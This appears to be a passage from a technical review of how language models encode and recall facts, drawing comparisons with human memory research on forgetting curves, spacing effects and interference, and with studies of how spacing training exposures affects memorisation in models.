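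Among the Gemma models that Calderon and colleagues tested, larger models encoded more facts and recalled a larger share of the facts they encoded. Without reasoning, the smallest model recalled 6% of its encoded facts, the 4-billion-parameter model 24% and the largest 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve recall. They found that the share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled rose with size and then levelled off, but this share can rise simply because a larger model encodes more facts.

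### Popular and rare facts

To compare popular and rare facts, Calderon and colleagues took those from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and those from the least visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning, the results were:

| Facts | Encoded | Recalled, as a share of those encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least visited fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

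The gap between popular and rare facts is 5 percentage points for encoding and 21 for recall. Multiplying the two columns gives overall recall of 84% for the popular facts and 60% for the rare ones. Encoding the rare facts as often as the popular ones would have raised their overall recall by only about 3 points. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had failed to encode many of the rare facts.

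Popularity may affect encoding substantially despite the small encoding gap, because both encoding scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. The model failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference. A harder set of facts could show a much larger gap.

Wording had little to do with these failures. Questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing did no better than conversational ones, and none of 104 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. The models had more trouble without the surrounding text or when they had to recall the fact in the opposite direction. The model trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies failed in a similar way. It could supply the employer after the preceding sentences but not after the name alone.

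### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They called this the reversal curse. Next-token training on "Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson" teaches the model to produce Paterson's name after the band's, but not the band's name after his.

Calderon and colleagues found a milder version in all but one of their models. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 83% of the facts it encoded and reverse questions about 74%. In multiple-choice tests, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

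A model can answer the multiple-choice question using only the direction it learned. When "Love and Money" is among the options, it can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist. A correct answer therefore shows that the fact is stored, but not that the model has linked Paterson's name to the band. Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere on the web, sometimes in the opposite order, so even a model that answers an open reverse question correctly may have learned the fact in that order.

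### How reasoning helps recall

By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but had not recalled directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, cutting the gap between the two from 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

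In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, so these gains did not come simply from more varied guesses. The Gemma models' answers became less consistent when the team only prompted them to think step by step. The benefit may therefore depend on training.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model apparently used the extra computation even though the text was meaningless. On the first set, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

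The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and found the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. They seem to supply some of the context that a bare question lacks.

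False intermediate facts can lead the model to a wrong answer. On the second set of questions, 71.1% of the answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but even among responses to the same question, those with true reasoning were more often correct. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it.

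### Which rare facts are missing

The older studies of long-tail facts by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues scored only whether a model answered correctly, so they could not distinguish facts the model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. Calderon and colleagues found that, for little-visited Wikipedia pages, recall failures are now more common than storage failures in the strongest models they tested. This also affects how to interpret the thresholds that Gu and colleagues estimated from questions about obscure entities, because some of those facts may have appeared often enough to be stored but not often enough to be recalled reliably.

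The finding may not extend to facts stated once on the open web. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it in training data, and they looked for facts that models had probably encoded. Page views measure how many people read an article, not how often a model trained on its facts, and a rarely visited page may still be copied and summarised many times elsewhere. Checking the questions with web search may also have favoured facts that appear on several websites.

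Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent, and expect that measuring frequency directly would show even stronger trends, but it could also show a much larger encoding gap. A single copy of a text had almost no effect on the Hubble models, so for facts that rare, the older explanation, that the model never stored them, is still more likely.

### Rewriting documents to create varied exposures

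If a document states a fact in only one way, developers can have a language model rewrite the document. Gu and colleagues used compact restatements to raise a fact's frequency, but this rewriting also aims to make the fact easier to recall. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as building a timeline, quizzing itself or linking the content to other knowledge. The model then wrote new training text using each strategy.

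They trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps with each type of text, generating about 4 billion words for every method that rewrote the documents. One test asked 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the other asked about companies' financial reports:

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
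| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No further training, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Adding paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because a model can restate a document in only so many ways, but Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Lin and colleagues attribute its advantage to greater variety, which they confirmed by measuring how much the generated documents overlapped in wording. Coverage of the answers does not explain the advantage, since the question-and-answer text covered the most.

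Applying the method to 16 times as many documents, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, substantially reduced recall of the original facts. Raising the learning rate and adding more ordinary pretraining text reversed the loss, even though the original documents' share of training fell from 80% to 2.5%. The number of training steps on those documents stayed the same. Lin and colleagues could not explain why the ordinary text helped.

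They then rewrote all of Wikipedia, producing 1 trillion tokens, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion more tokens, half from four passes through this text and half from ordinary data. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On two tests of more common facts, accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points.

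Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, compared training on rewritten text to retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens generated from 265 stories. The four rewriting methods were paraphrasing, Active Reading, questions with explained answers, and EntiGraph, a method from earlier work on synthetic continued pretraining that writes about the relationships between the people and things in a document. Performance with each method levelled off below that of retrieval.

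Combining Active Reading documents with questions and answers in equal parts overcame this limit. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text and reached 67.0%, a relative improvement of 2.6% over retrieval. Writing each document with a particular question in mind increased that improvement to 4.4%. Han and colleagues also combined documents about the stories with questions about unrelated medical records. This improved the results, though less than questions about the stories did, which supports their view that documents mainly teach the facts while questions also teach the model how to recall them.

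Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval on the stories, a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many generated tokens as there are in the originals, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as many. These are extrapolations, because their runs stopped at about 50 times the original text.

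## What human memory research found about spacing and interference

Psychologists have studied forgetting, repetition and interference between memories since the late nineteenth century. In a typical experiment, people learn a list of words or facts, study it again after a gap, and take a test after a further delay. The experimenter can set the gap and the delay separately, which is hard to do with facts in a shuffled training corpus.

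### The forgetting curve

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus ran the first such experiments on himself. His book *Memory* (1885) describes 163 tests from 1879 and 1880. In most of them, he memorized eight series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each series twice without a mistake. He relearned the same series after an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days. He measured retention by the percentage of time he saved the second time. If learning took 1,000 seconds and relearning took 600, he had saved 40%. Relearning can go faster even when a person can't recall the list, so savings, like log-probability in a language model, can detect memories that a recall test would miss.

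More than a century later, Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. They compared his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication:

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
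| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus lost more than half of what he had learned within an hour, but only another 23 percentage points over the following month. He summarized his results in a formula, where *t* is the time in minutes:

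savings (%) = 184 ÷ ((log₁₀ *t*)^1.25 + 1.84)

The formula gives 21% after 31 days, which matches what he observed, and 30% after one day, when he observed 34%. He described it as only a shorthand for his own results. Murre and Dros found that it fitted his data better than the alternatives they tried, but that a sum of two exponential curves fitted Dros's data much better than the formula did. Seven data points per person are too few to determine the shape of the curve, which is also unsettled for language models.

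Dros's low score at 31 days may be partly due to the schedule. He learned all the lists for that interval near the start of the experiment, and the time he needed to learn a new list then rose by an average of 2.7 seconds per day. Correcting for this raises the score from 4% to 14%.

In 1897, Adolf Jost proposed the law that if two memories are equally strong but differ in age, the older one will fade more slowly. Suppose a memory's strength falls in proportion to *t*^(−0.3), where *t* is its age, and two memories both have a strength of 0.50, one of them a day old and the other ten days old. After ten more days, the younger memory will have fallen to 0.24 and the older one to 0.41. If both memories instead lost the same fraction of their strength every day, they would stay equal, which would contradict Jost's law. Jost also proposed that another repetition helps the older memory more, which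 is one way of describing the benefit of spaced study.

Flashcard software now records forgetting on a far larger scale. *Unbounded Human Learning* (Reddy, Labutov and colleagues, 2016) analysed 859,591 reviews by 2,742 people. Its forgetting models predicted recall better when they included the time since the last review, but a model that used only each person's ability and each card's difficulty did about as well as the best of them. *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (Schill, 2026) built Jost's law into a model with seven parameters, which predicted recall almost as accurately as a leading model with 34. Schill warns that a good fit is weak evidence about other schedules, because such records cover only the gaps that existing software used; measuring the effect of the gap requires an experiment.

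### How much spacing helps

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined results from 317 experiments comparing massed with spaced study. When total study time was equal, people recalled 47.3% of the material after spaced study and 36.7% after massed study. Only 12 of 271 comparisons showed no benefit from spacing.

Studying an item counted as massed only if it was continuous or had a break of less than a second. Seeing a word twice with a few other words in between counted as spaced, and by that standard exposures 100 training steps apart would too. The evidence also comes mostly from short experiments. In 229 of the 271 comparisons, people were tested within ten minutes of last studying the material.

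Lengthening an existing gap between study sessions helps only up to a point. Cepeda and colleagues found that the best gap was under a minute for tests within a minute, and at least a month for tests six months or more later. Many of these comparisons were between experiments that also differed in difficulty. Some well-known studies were also flawed because they made people relearn everything perfectly in each session. People forget more over a longer gap, so those with longer gaps also got more practice.

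Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, avoided these problems with one large online experiment. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as the European country that eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). In the first session, each person practised until they had answered every question correctly once. In the second session, between three minutes and 105 days later, they went through all the questions twice and saw the correct answer each time. They took the final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that. The team randomly assigned people to one of 26 combinations of gap and delay, and excluded any fact that a person already knew.

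At every delay, recall rose steeply as the gap grew, reached a peak and then declined gradually. The team estimated the best gaps by fitting smooth curves to the results. The last column compares the best gap they actually tested with the gap of three minutes:

| Delay before the test | Best gap | Best gap as a share of the delay | Relative improvement in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
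| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The best gap therefore grows with the delay but shrinks as a share of it. A gap that is too long hurts retention much less than one that is too short. Recognition tests, in which people chose from five answers, showed the same pattern, but spacing helped less. *Optimizing Distributed Practice* also found, in two laboratory experiments with tests up to six months later, that retention rose steeply and then declined gradually as the gap grew.

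Two parts of the curve that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to their data explain the peak. A longer gap lowers recall immediately after the second session, because people have forgotten more between sessions. It also slows later forgetting, up to a point. This slower forgetting matters more the longer the delay before the test, so when the delay is short, the initial loss soon outweighs it as the gap grows.

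The evidence is less clear on how to arrange three or more sessions. Many designers of learning software make each gap longer than the last. Across the 22 comparisons in the meta-analysis, people recalled 62.0% of the material with expanding gaps and 58.6% with equal gaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why spacing helps

One explanation is that people pay less attention to something they have just seen, so an immediate repeat adds little. In support, one experiment found that placing two presentations close together weakens memory for the second, not the first. But if the cause were a lack of effort, rewarding people for remembering should reduce the spacing effect, and it does not. Reduced attention also does not easily explain why the best gap between presentations depends on the delay before the test. If a longer gap only made the repeat stronger, without changing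 how quickly the memory faded, the gap that produced the strongest memory would be best at every delay.

Another explanation is based on context. A memory includes some of the circumstances in which it formed, such as the learner's surroundings, mood and recent thoughts. These drift over time, and recall is easier when the circumstances of the test resemble those of study. Two sessions close together have almost the same context, so the second adds little to the chance of a match at the test. Sessions further apart cover a wider range of contexts, so at least one is more likely to match.

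Simple simulations of this process reproduce both the peak and how it moves with the delay. A model with a single rate of drift can explain spacing effects over minutes or over weeks, but not both. *Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models* (Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues) describes a model in which different parts of the context drift at different rates. Given only the ordinary forgetting curve for the material, this model correctly predicted the best gaps in four experiments.

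There is also evidence against the context account. When experimenters make people process an item differently each time, recall often does not improve. In several experiments with language models, by contrast, varied wording greatly improved recall. If spacing helps people because two contexts are better than one, then spacing two different words apart should also raise the chance of recalling at least one of them, but Ross and Landauer found in 1978 that it did not.

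A third possibility is that the second session prompts people to retrieve the memory of the first. Retrieval strengthens the memory, but if the gap is too long, there is nothing left to retrieve. In one experiment, longer gaps helped only when the task required people to retrieve the earlier presentation. This account predicts that some intermediate gap is best, but researchers have not shown that it predicts a longer best gap when the test comes later.

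### A formal model of spacing

The psychologists Philip Pavlik and John Anderson proposed that a repetition fades faster if the memory is still strong when it occurs. They introduced the idea in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect* (2003) and developed it in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory* (2005). Each time a person studies an item, the model adds a trace that fades as a power of time. The item's activation, *m*, combines all its traces:

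*m* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*₁) + *t*₂^(−*d*₂) + …)

Here *t*₁ is the number of seconds since the first study, *t*₂ the number since the second, and so on. Each trace has its own decay rate *d*, which depends on the activation just before the trace formed:

*d* = *c* × *e*^*m* + *a*

The probability of recall then follows from the activation at the time of the test:

probability of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^((*τ* − *m*) ÷ *s*))

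The constant *τ* is the activation at which recall is 50% likely, and *s* sets how sharply recall rises around that point. The full model also adjusts for the person, the item and the effort involved. In the 2003 experiment, 40 people learned English translations of Japanese words, and the best-fitting values were *a* = 0.167, *c* = 0.232, *τ* = −0.669 and *s* = 0.252.

Suppose that someone studies a word and sees it again 10 seconds later. Before the first study there is no activation, so the first trace has the minimum decay rate, 0.167. After 10 seconds, *e*^*m* is 10^(−0.167), or 0.68, and the second trace gets a decay rate of 0.232 × 0.68 + 0.167 = 0.32. If the repetition comes after 1,000 seconds instead, *e*^*m* has fallen to 0.32, and the decay rate is only 0.24. The model then gives these probabilities of recall:

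| Time from the repetition to the test | Repetition after 10 seconds | Repetition after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 75% | 71% |
| 1,000 seconds | 31% | 42% |
| 10,000 seconds | 7% | 14% |

The early repetition is slightly better for an immediate test, but its memory trace fades so fast that the later repetition's trace is soon stronger. In the 2003 experiment, people likewise scored lower during the first session on words practised at wider gaps, but higher on the same words in a second session one or seven days later. The benefit of wider gaps was larger for words they had practised more often.

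The model does less well over months. As the delay grows, the best gap gets longer but becomes a smaller share of the delay, and Cepeda and colleagues could not make the model fit both trends. Lindsey and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulations and found that, for three sessions, the model nearly always predicts that a longer first gap and a shorter second one work best. But the few relevant experiments seem to favour equal or expanding gaps, as Lindsey and colleagues' own context model predicts for most material.

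To fit the scores from the second session, Pavlik and Anderson also had to assume that forgetting slows down between sessions. In their model, an hour outside the laboratory counts as just under two minutes of the experiment. They attribute this to learning more Japanese words, which harms memory for earlier ones more than ordinary life does.

### Interference between memories

The standard way to measure such damage is to teach people two lists of word pairs. The first list pairs each cue word with a response, such as "table" with "river", and the second pairs the same cues with new responses, such as "table" with "coin". Psychologists call this the A-B, A-C design. Interference is retroactive if learning "coin" makes "river" harder to recall, and proactive if having learned "river" makes "coin" harder to recall. A control group learns only one list, or learns a second list with different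 cues.

Barnes and Underwood used this design in their 1959 paper *"Fate" of First-List Associations in Transfer Theory*. After 20 rounds of practice on the second list, people could still give about half of the responses from the first. The experimenters asked for both responses to each cue, so choosing the wrong one can't fully explain the loss.

Proactive interference can be just as severe. In *Interference and Forgetting* (1957), Benton Underwood compared many published experiments that had tested people a day after they learned a list. People who had learned no earlier lists in the laboratory remembered about 75% of the list, while those who had learned many remembered about 25%. The experiments also differed in their materials and methods, but the trend was strong. Underwood concluded that most of the forgetting that psychologists had measured was caused by lists people had learned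 earlier in the same laboratory.

Proactive interference may explain some of Ebbinghaus's rapid forgetting, since he memorized more than 1,200 series of syllables for his forgetting curve alone. It may also be why Dros took longer to learn new lists as his experiment went on, although Murre and Dros could not rule out fatigue.

Facts can interfere even when they do not contradict each other. In 1974, John Anderson taught participants sentences that placed a person in a location, such as a hippie in a park. Some people and places appeared in one sentence, and others in two or three. Participants then judged whether they had studied particular sentences. They took about 1.11 seconds to recognize a sentence whose person and place appeared nowhere else, and about 1.36 seconds when both appeared in three sentences. Anderson called this slowdown the fan effect. In his explanation, a concept has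 a limited amount of activation to share among the facts connected to it, so each fact gets less when there are more of them.

The fan effect mainly slows people down, and it depends on how the facts relate to each other. Smith, Adams and Schorr found in 1978 that additional facts caused little or no slowing when they fitted into one familiar situation, such as christening a ship. This helps explain how experts can know thousands of facts about one subject and still answer questions quickly.

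### Two learning systems

If new learning can damage old memories, a brain that learns quickly risks losing what it already knows. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain reduces this risk by dividing learning between two systems.

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores each new experience quickly, using a small and distinctive set of active cells so that similar experiences overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, uses overlapping patterns, which let it learn what many experiences have in common. Because of that overlap, a large change made for one experience would disrupt others, so the neocortex changes only slightly each time. The hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, partly during sleep, which gives the neocortex many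 small exposures to them, mixed with exposures to other experiences.

McClelland and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small artificial neural network that had learned facts about birds, fish and plants. They then trained it on facts about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone was fast but disrupted the network's earlier learning about other animals. Mixing the penguin with the earlier examples took longer but caused little disruption.

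Evidence from brain damage supports the division. People with damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty forming new memories of events, and often lose recent memories while keeping older ones. Kim and Fanselow found a similar pattern in 1992 in rats that had learned to fear a chamber where they received electric shocks. Damaging the hippocampus a day later removed almost all of this fear, but damaging it after 28 days had little effect. The theory predicts this result if the memory had moved to the neocortex by then.

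Later work showed that the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. Rats that already know where several foods are in a familiar arena can learn the location of a new food in a single trial, and two days later the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. In 2016, McClelland and other researchers revised the theory to allow for fast cortical learning when new information fits what the animal already knows.

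A language model has no separate system that stores an experience at once and replays it later, but shuffling the corpus gives it interleaved training from the start. A comparison between people and language models should test whether these human findings also hold for models:

- With the number of exposures and the delay before the test held constant, spaced study gives better recall than massed study.
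- The best gap grows with the delay but becomes a smaller share of it.
- Closely spaced repetitions can give better results in an immediate test and worse ones later.
- Of two equally strong memories, the older fades more slowly.
- Both earlier and later learning can interfere with a memory, especially when they attach a different answer to the same cue.
- Mixing new material with old protects the old, at the cost of slower learning.

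## Whether spreading out the same exposures helps a language model

To isolate the effect of the gap between exposures, an experimenter has to hold fixed the number of exposures, the step at which the last one occurs, the learning rate, and the number of steps from the last exposure to the test. Cepeda and colleagues met the equivalent conditions with people. They measured the delay to the test from the second study session, so a longer gap between sessions did not shorten that delay.

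For a language model, the experiment could use several hundred invented facts with ten exposures each. Every fact would have its last exposure at the same point in training, with the earlier nine spaced at gaps of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The experimenter would then measure each fact's log-probability, and test whether the model can recall it, at many points afterwards.

### What forgetting alone predicts

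The toy forgetting curve used earlier shows why the time of the last exposure has to be fixed. Every exposure adds one unit of gain, and the share left after *t* steps is

R(*t*) = 1 − ln *t* ÷ ln 10,000

Suppose that a fact has three exposures and the test comes at step 5,000. Treating massed exposures as simultaneous, the curve gives:

| Schedule | Steps of the three exposures | Gain left at step 5,000 |
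|---|---|---|
| Spaced | 0, 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.31 |
| Massed, early | all at 0 | 0.23 |
| Massed, middle | all at 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Massed, late | all at 2,000 | 0.39 |

In this toy model, gaps between exposures do not strengthen a memory. Yet the spaced schedule beats the early massed one by a third, roughly ties with the middle one and falls a fifth short of the late one. An experimenter could report that spacing helps, has no effect or hurts, depending only on when the massed exposures occurred.

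If the time of the last exposure is fixed, forgetting alone always favours massed over spaced exposures, because massing makes the earlier exposures more recent. People nevertheless do better with spaced study in this comparison. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) notes that the standard equation for fading traces in models of human memory does not produce this spacing effect, which is why Pavlik and Anderson let the decay rate vary.

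Even a tie between the spaced schedule and the late massed one would be evidence that gaps help a language model. In the toy example, the spaced schedule beats the late massed one only if the second and third massed exposures each add less than about two thirds of what the first adds.

Spreading exposures out could help a model retain something of more facts even if the gaps themselves have no effect. Suppose a fact gets 50 exposures in a run of 250,000 steps, and only exposures in the last 10,000 steps leave any trace. If all 50 come together at a random point, there is a 4% chance that they fall within those last steps. If each comes at its own random point, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. The average gain per fact is the same, but grouping the exposures gives a few facts far more than is needed to retain them and gives the rest nothing.

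### How a gap could make an exposure worth more

Spacing out exposures may help by letting the model's error grow between them. In next-token training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. If an exposure has just raised that probability to 0.9, an immediate repeat produces a gradient proportional to 0.1. If the probability has fallen to 0.3 by the next exposure, the gradient is seven times as large.

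When a model barely knows a fact, one exposure does little to weaken the effect of the next. Raising the fact's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 shrinks the next update by only 5%. Chang and colleagues likewise found that exposures after the first, spaced 100 steps apart, each added roughly the same amount.

Larger updates alone also don't make spaced exposures better for retention than massed ones. Suppose that a memory has a single strength, that each exposure raises this strength by 60% of the gap between its current value and a maximum of 1, and that later fading depends only on the current strength. Just before the final exposure, a memory built by spaced exposures is weaker than one built by massed exposures because it has faded more. The final exposure strengthens it more, but it is still the weaker memory afterward and remains so as both fade.

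The outcome changes if a memory has two parts, one that learns and fades quickly and one that does both slowly. Let each exposure add 50% of the remaining error to the fast part and 10% to the slow part. The gaps in the spaced schedule are long enough for the fast part to disappear, while the slow part does not fade at all. After three exposures, the total strength is:

| Time of the test | Massed | Spaced |
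|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the last exposure | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| After the fast part has faded | 0.16 | 0.27 |

In the massed schedule, the fast part removes most of the error before the slow part can learn from it. Spacing the exposures lets the error become large again before each one, so the slow part learns more. This matches the pattern in people, who can do better on an immediate test but worse on a later one when repetitions are close together. Language models forget quickly at first and then slowly, as a mixture of fast and slow parts would, but such a curve can have other causes.

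Copies in the same batch share one update, so three copies triple the passage's weight in a gradient computed before the model has learned from any of them. In plain gradient descent with small steps, this would have nearly the same effect as three consecutive updates. But most large runs use optimizers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and many also cap unusually large gradients. Tripling the passage's weight may then move the parameters less than three times as far.

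A gap also changes the parameters that the next exposure starts from. Exposures a few steps apart update the model in nearly the same state, so they may reinforce a change that works only while the other parameters don't change. After a thousand updates from other text, a new exposure must repair any damage from those updates, and the repaired memory may depend less on parameters that other text often changes. This resembles the context explanation of the spacing effect in people, but no experiment has isolated this mechanism in a language model.

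### Comparisons with equal numbers of exposures

No pretraining-scale experiment appears to have varied only the gaps between exposures to a fact while keeping the number of exposures and the time of the last one fixed. Several experiments meet some of these conditions.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compares spaced and consecutive repeats, using models with 59 million to 511 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens of web text, repeated several times. In the spaced order, the model went through the whole corpus before starting it again. In the consecutive order, it repeated one slice of the corpus the full number of times before moving on to the next. Both orders used the same texts and the same number of repeats.

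Consecutive repeats raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. In another of their experiments, drawing half of the training text from a subset repeated eight times raised it by at most 0.034. Reshuffling the slices on each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. This makes the gaps irregular without changing their average, so irregularity seems to matter little. For biological learning, by contrast, *The right time to learn* (2016) describes models of signals inside nerve cells that predict a benefit from irregular intervals.

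Predicting new text well is different from remembering facts. Chai and Xiong also measured the gap in loss between new text and text the model had trained on, which is closer to a measure of memory. After consecutive repeats this gap nearly vanished, so the model had kept little specific memory of its training text. But with eight passes, the model would also last see a text much earlier in the consecutive order, on average about 4 billion tokens before the end of training, compared with 0.5 billion in the spaced order. The learning rate also fell during each run, so the last exposures and the text after them changed the parameters by different amounts in the two orders.

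Two experiments described earlier gave different results. Tirumala and colleagues found that the interval between repetitions made almost no difference, while Huang and colleagues' models learned an invented task better from evenly spread examples than from bursts. The second experiment does not show whether the spacing helped or the long wait between bursts hurt.

The Hubble models provide the best evidence on individual texts because their copies were randomly assigned. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the same texts either throughout the run or only during the last quarter. The model memorized more when the texts came in the last quarter, even though the gaps between copies were a quarter as long. For a text with 16 copies, the average gap would shrink from about 3,000 steps to 750.

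Forgetting alone would produce this result, since the late copies were more recent on average. If the longer gaps had a benefit of their own, it was too small to make up for the difference in recency. When two study schedules end at about the same time, people usually remember more from the one with longer gaps, up to a point. The comparison between the two runs is limited because the last copy did not come at exactly the same step in both and because copies 750 steps apart are hardly massed.

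### What happens between the exposures

The content of the intervening training steps can matter more than their number, but forgetting curves don't account for it. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained Pythia models on 100 news articles for five rounds, with ten updates in a row on each article before moving to the next. They kept the articles in the same order every round or shuffled them each time. Both schedules had the same number of exposures and the same average gap.

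In the fixed order, the loss on the first article rose as expected when training moved on to other articles. During the second round, though, it peaked around the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article came up again, a 1-billion-parameter model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that round. The model showed no such recovery with random orders. Over rounds two to five, the average loss on each article just before its next exposure was 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with random ones. The fixed order also gave lower losses at the three other model sizes tested, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

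The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned their order in the ordinary way. Training made the model's internal representations of neighbouring articles more alike, and an update on one article then reduced the loss on those near it. Reversing part of the sequence weakened the effect only slightly, which suggests that the model learned a similarity between neighbouring articles rather than their order. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple simulation with one set of parameters that changed quickly and another that changed slowly.

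They also compared the model's internal activity on the first article at different points in training. The activity changed less between points in later rounds, and they infer that each return to an article makes its representation more resistant to updates from other articles. Spaced exposures would need to produce some resistance of this kind to have a durable benefit. However, the experiment had no group that received all five rounds of an article back to back, so repetition alone might have produced the same resistance.

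This recovery has little chance to occur in ordinary pretraining, because shuffling keeps facts from reappearing among the same passages, and a passage usually gets a single update shared with thousands of others. When Yang and colleagues gave each article one update per round, they saw only slight recovery, and only at a higher learning rate.

Gaps do not necessarily prevent a new fact from affecting unrelated answers either. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on 1,320 texts, one text per experiment. One text claimed that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model was more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin. The team calls this priming and measures it as follows, averaging over unrelated sentence openings on the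 same theme:

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

Priming was strong when the keyword had a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in its own text before training, and weak above that. In the main experiments, the text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight. Further experiments varied the spacing from one presentation in every batch to one every 50 batches. The relationship between keyword probability and priming held at every spacing. With one presentation every 20 batches, it was clear after three presentations.

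If varied surroundings taught a model to confine a fact to its proper context, one might expect wider gaps to weaken this relationship. The experiment does not settle whether a model learns this, because a correlation can persist while the amount of priming changes. It also tested the models as soon as the presentations ended, so its results are evidence about learning rather than retention.

Changing the text or the parameter updates did reduce priming. Rewriting a surprising text to introduce its idea in smaller steps cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates cut priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2 and left the memory of the original text largely intact.

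### Spaced Repetition Training

Flashcard programs adjust the gap between reviews of a card to how well a person remembers it. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted one such method, SuperMemo-2, to continued pretraining. Their version, Spaced Repetition Training (SRT), chooses which old and new texts go into each batch.

Each text has an interval, a count of successful reviews and an ease factor, which starts at 2.5 and controls how quickly the interval grows. When the text comes up, the model's perplexity on it, calculated before the update, gives a score *q* from 0 to 5. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, and one of 5,000 or more earns a 0. The ease factor then changes according to the rule

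new ease = old ease + 0.1 − (5 − *q*) × (0.08 + 0.02 × (5 − *q*))

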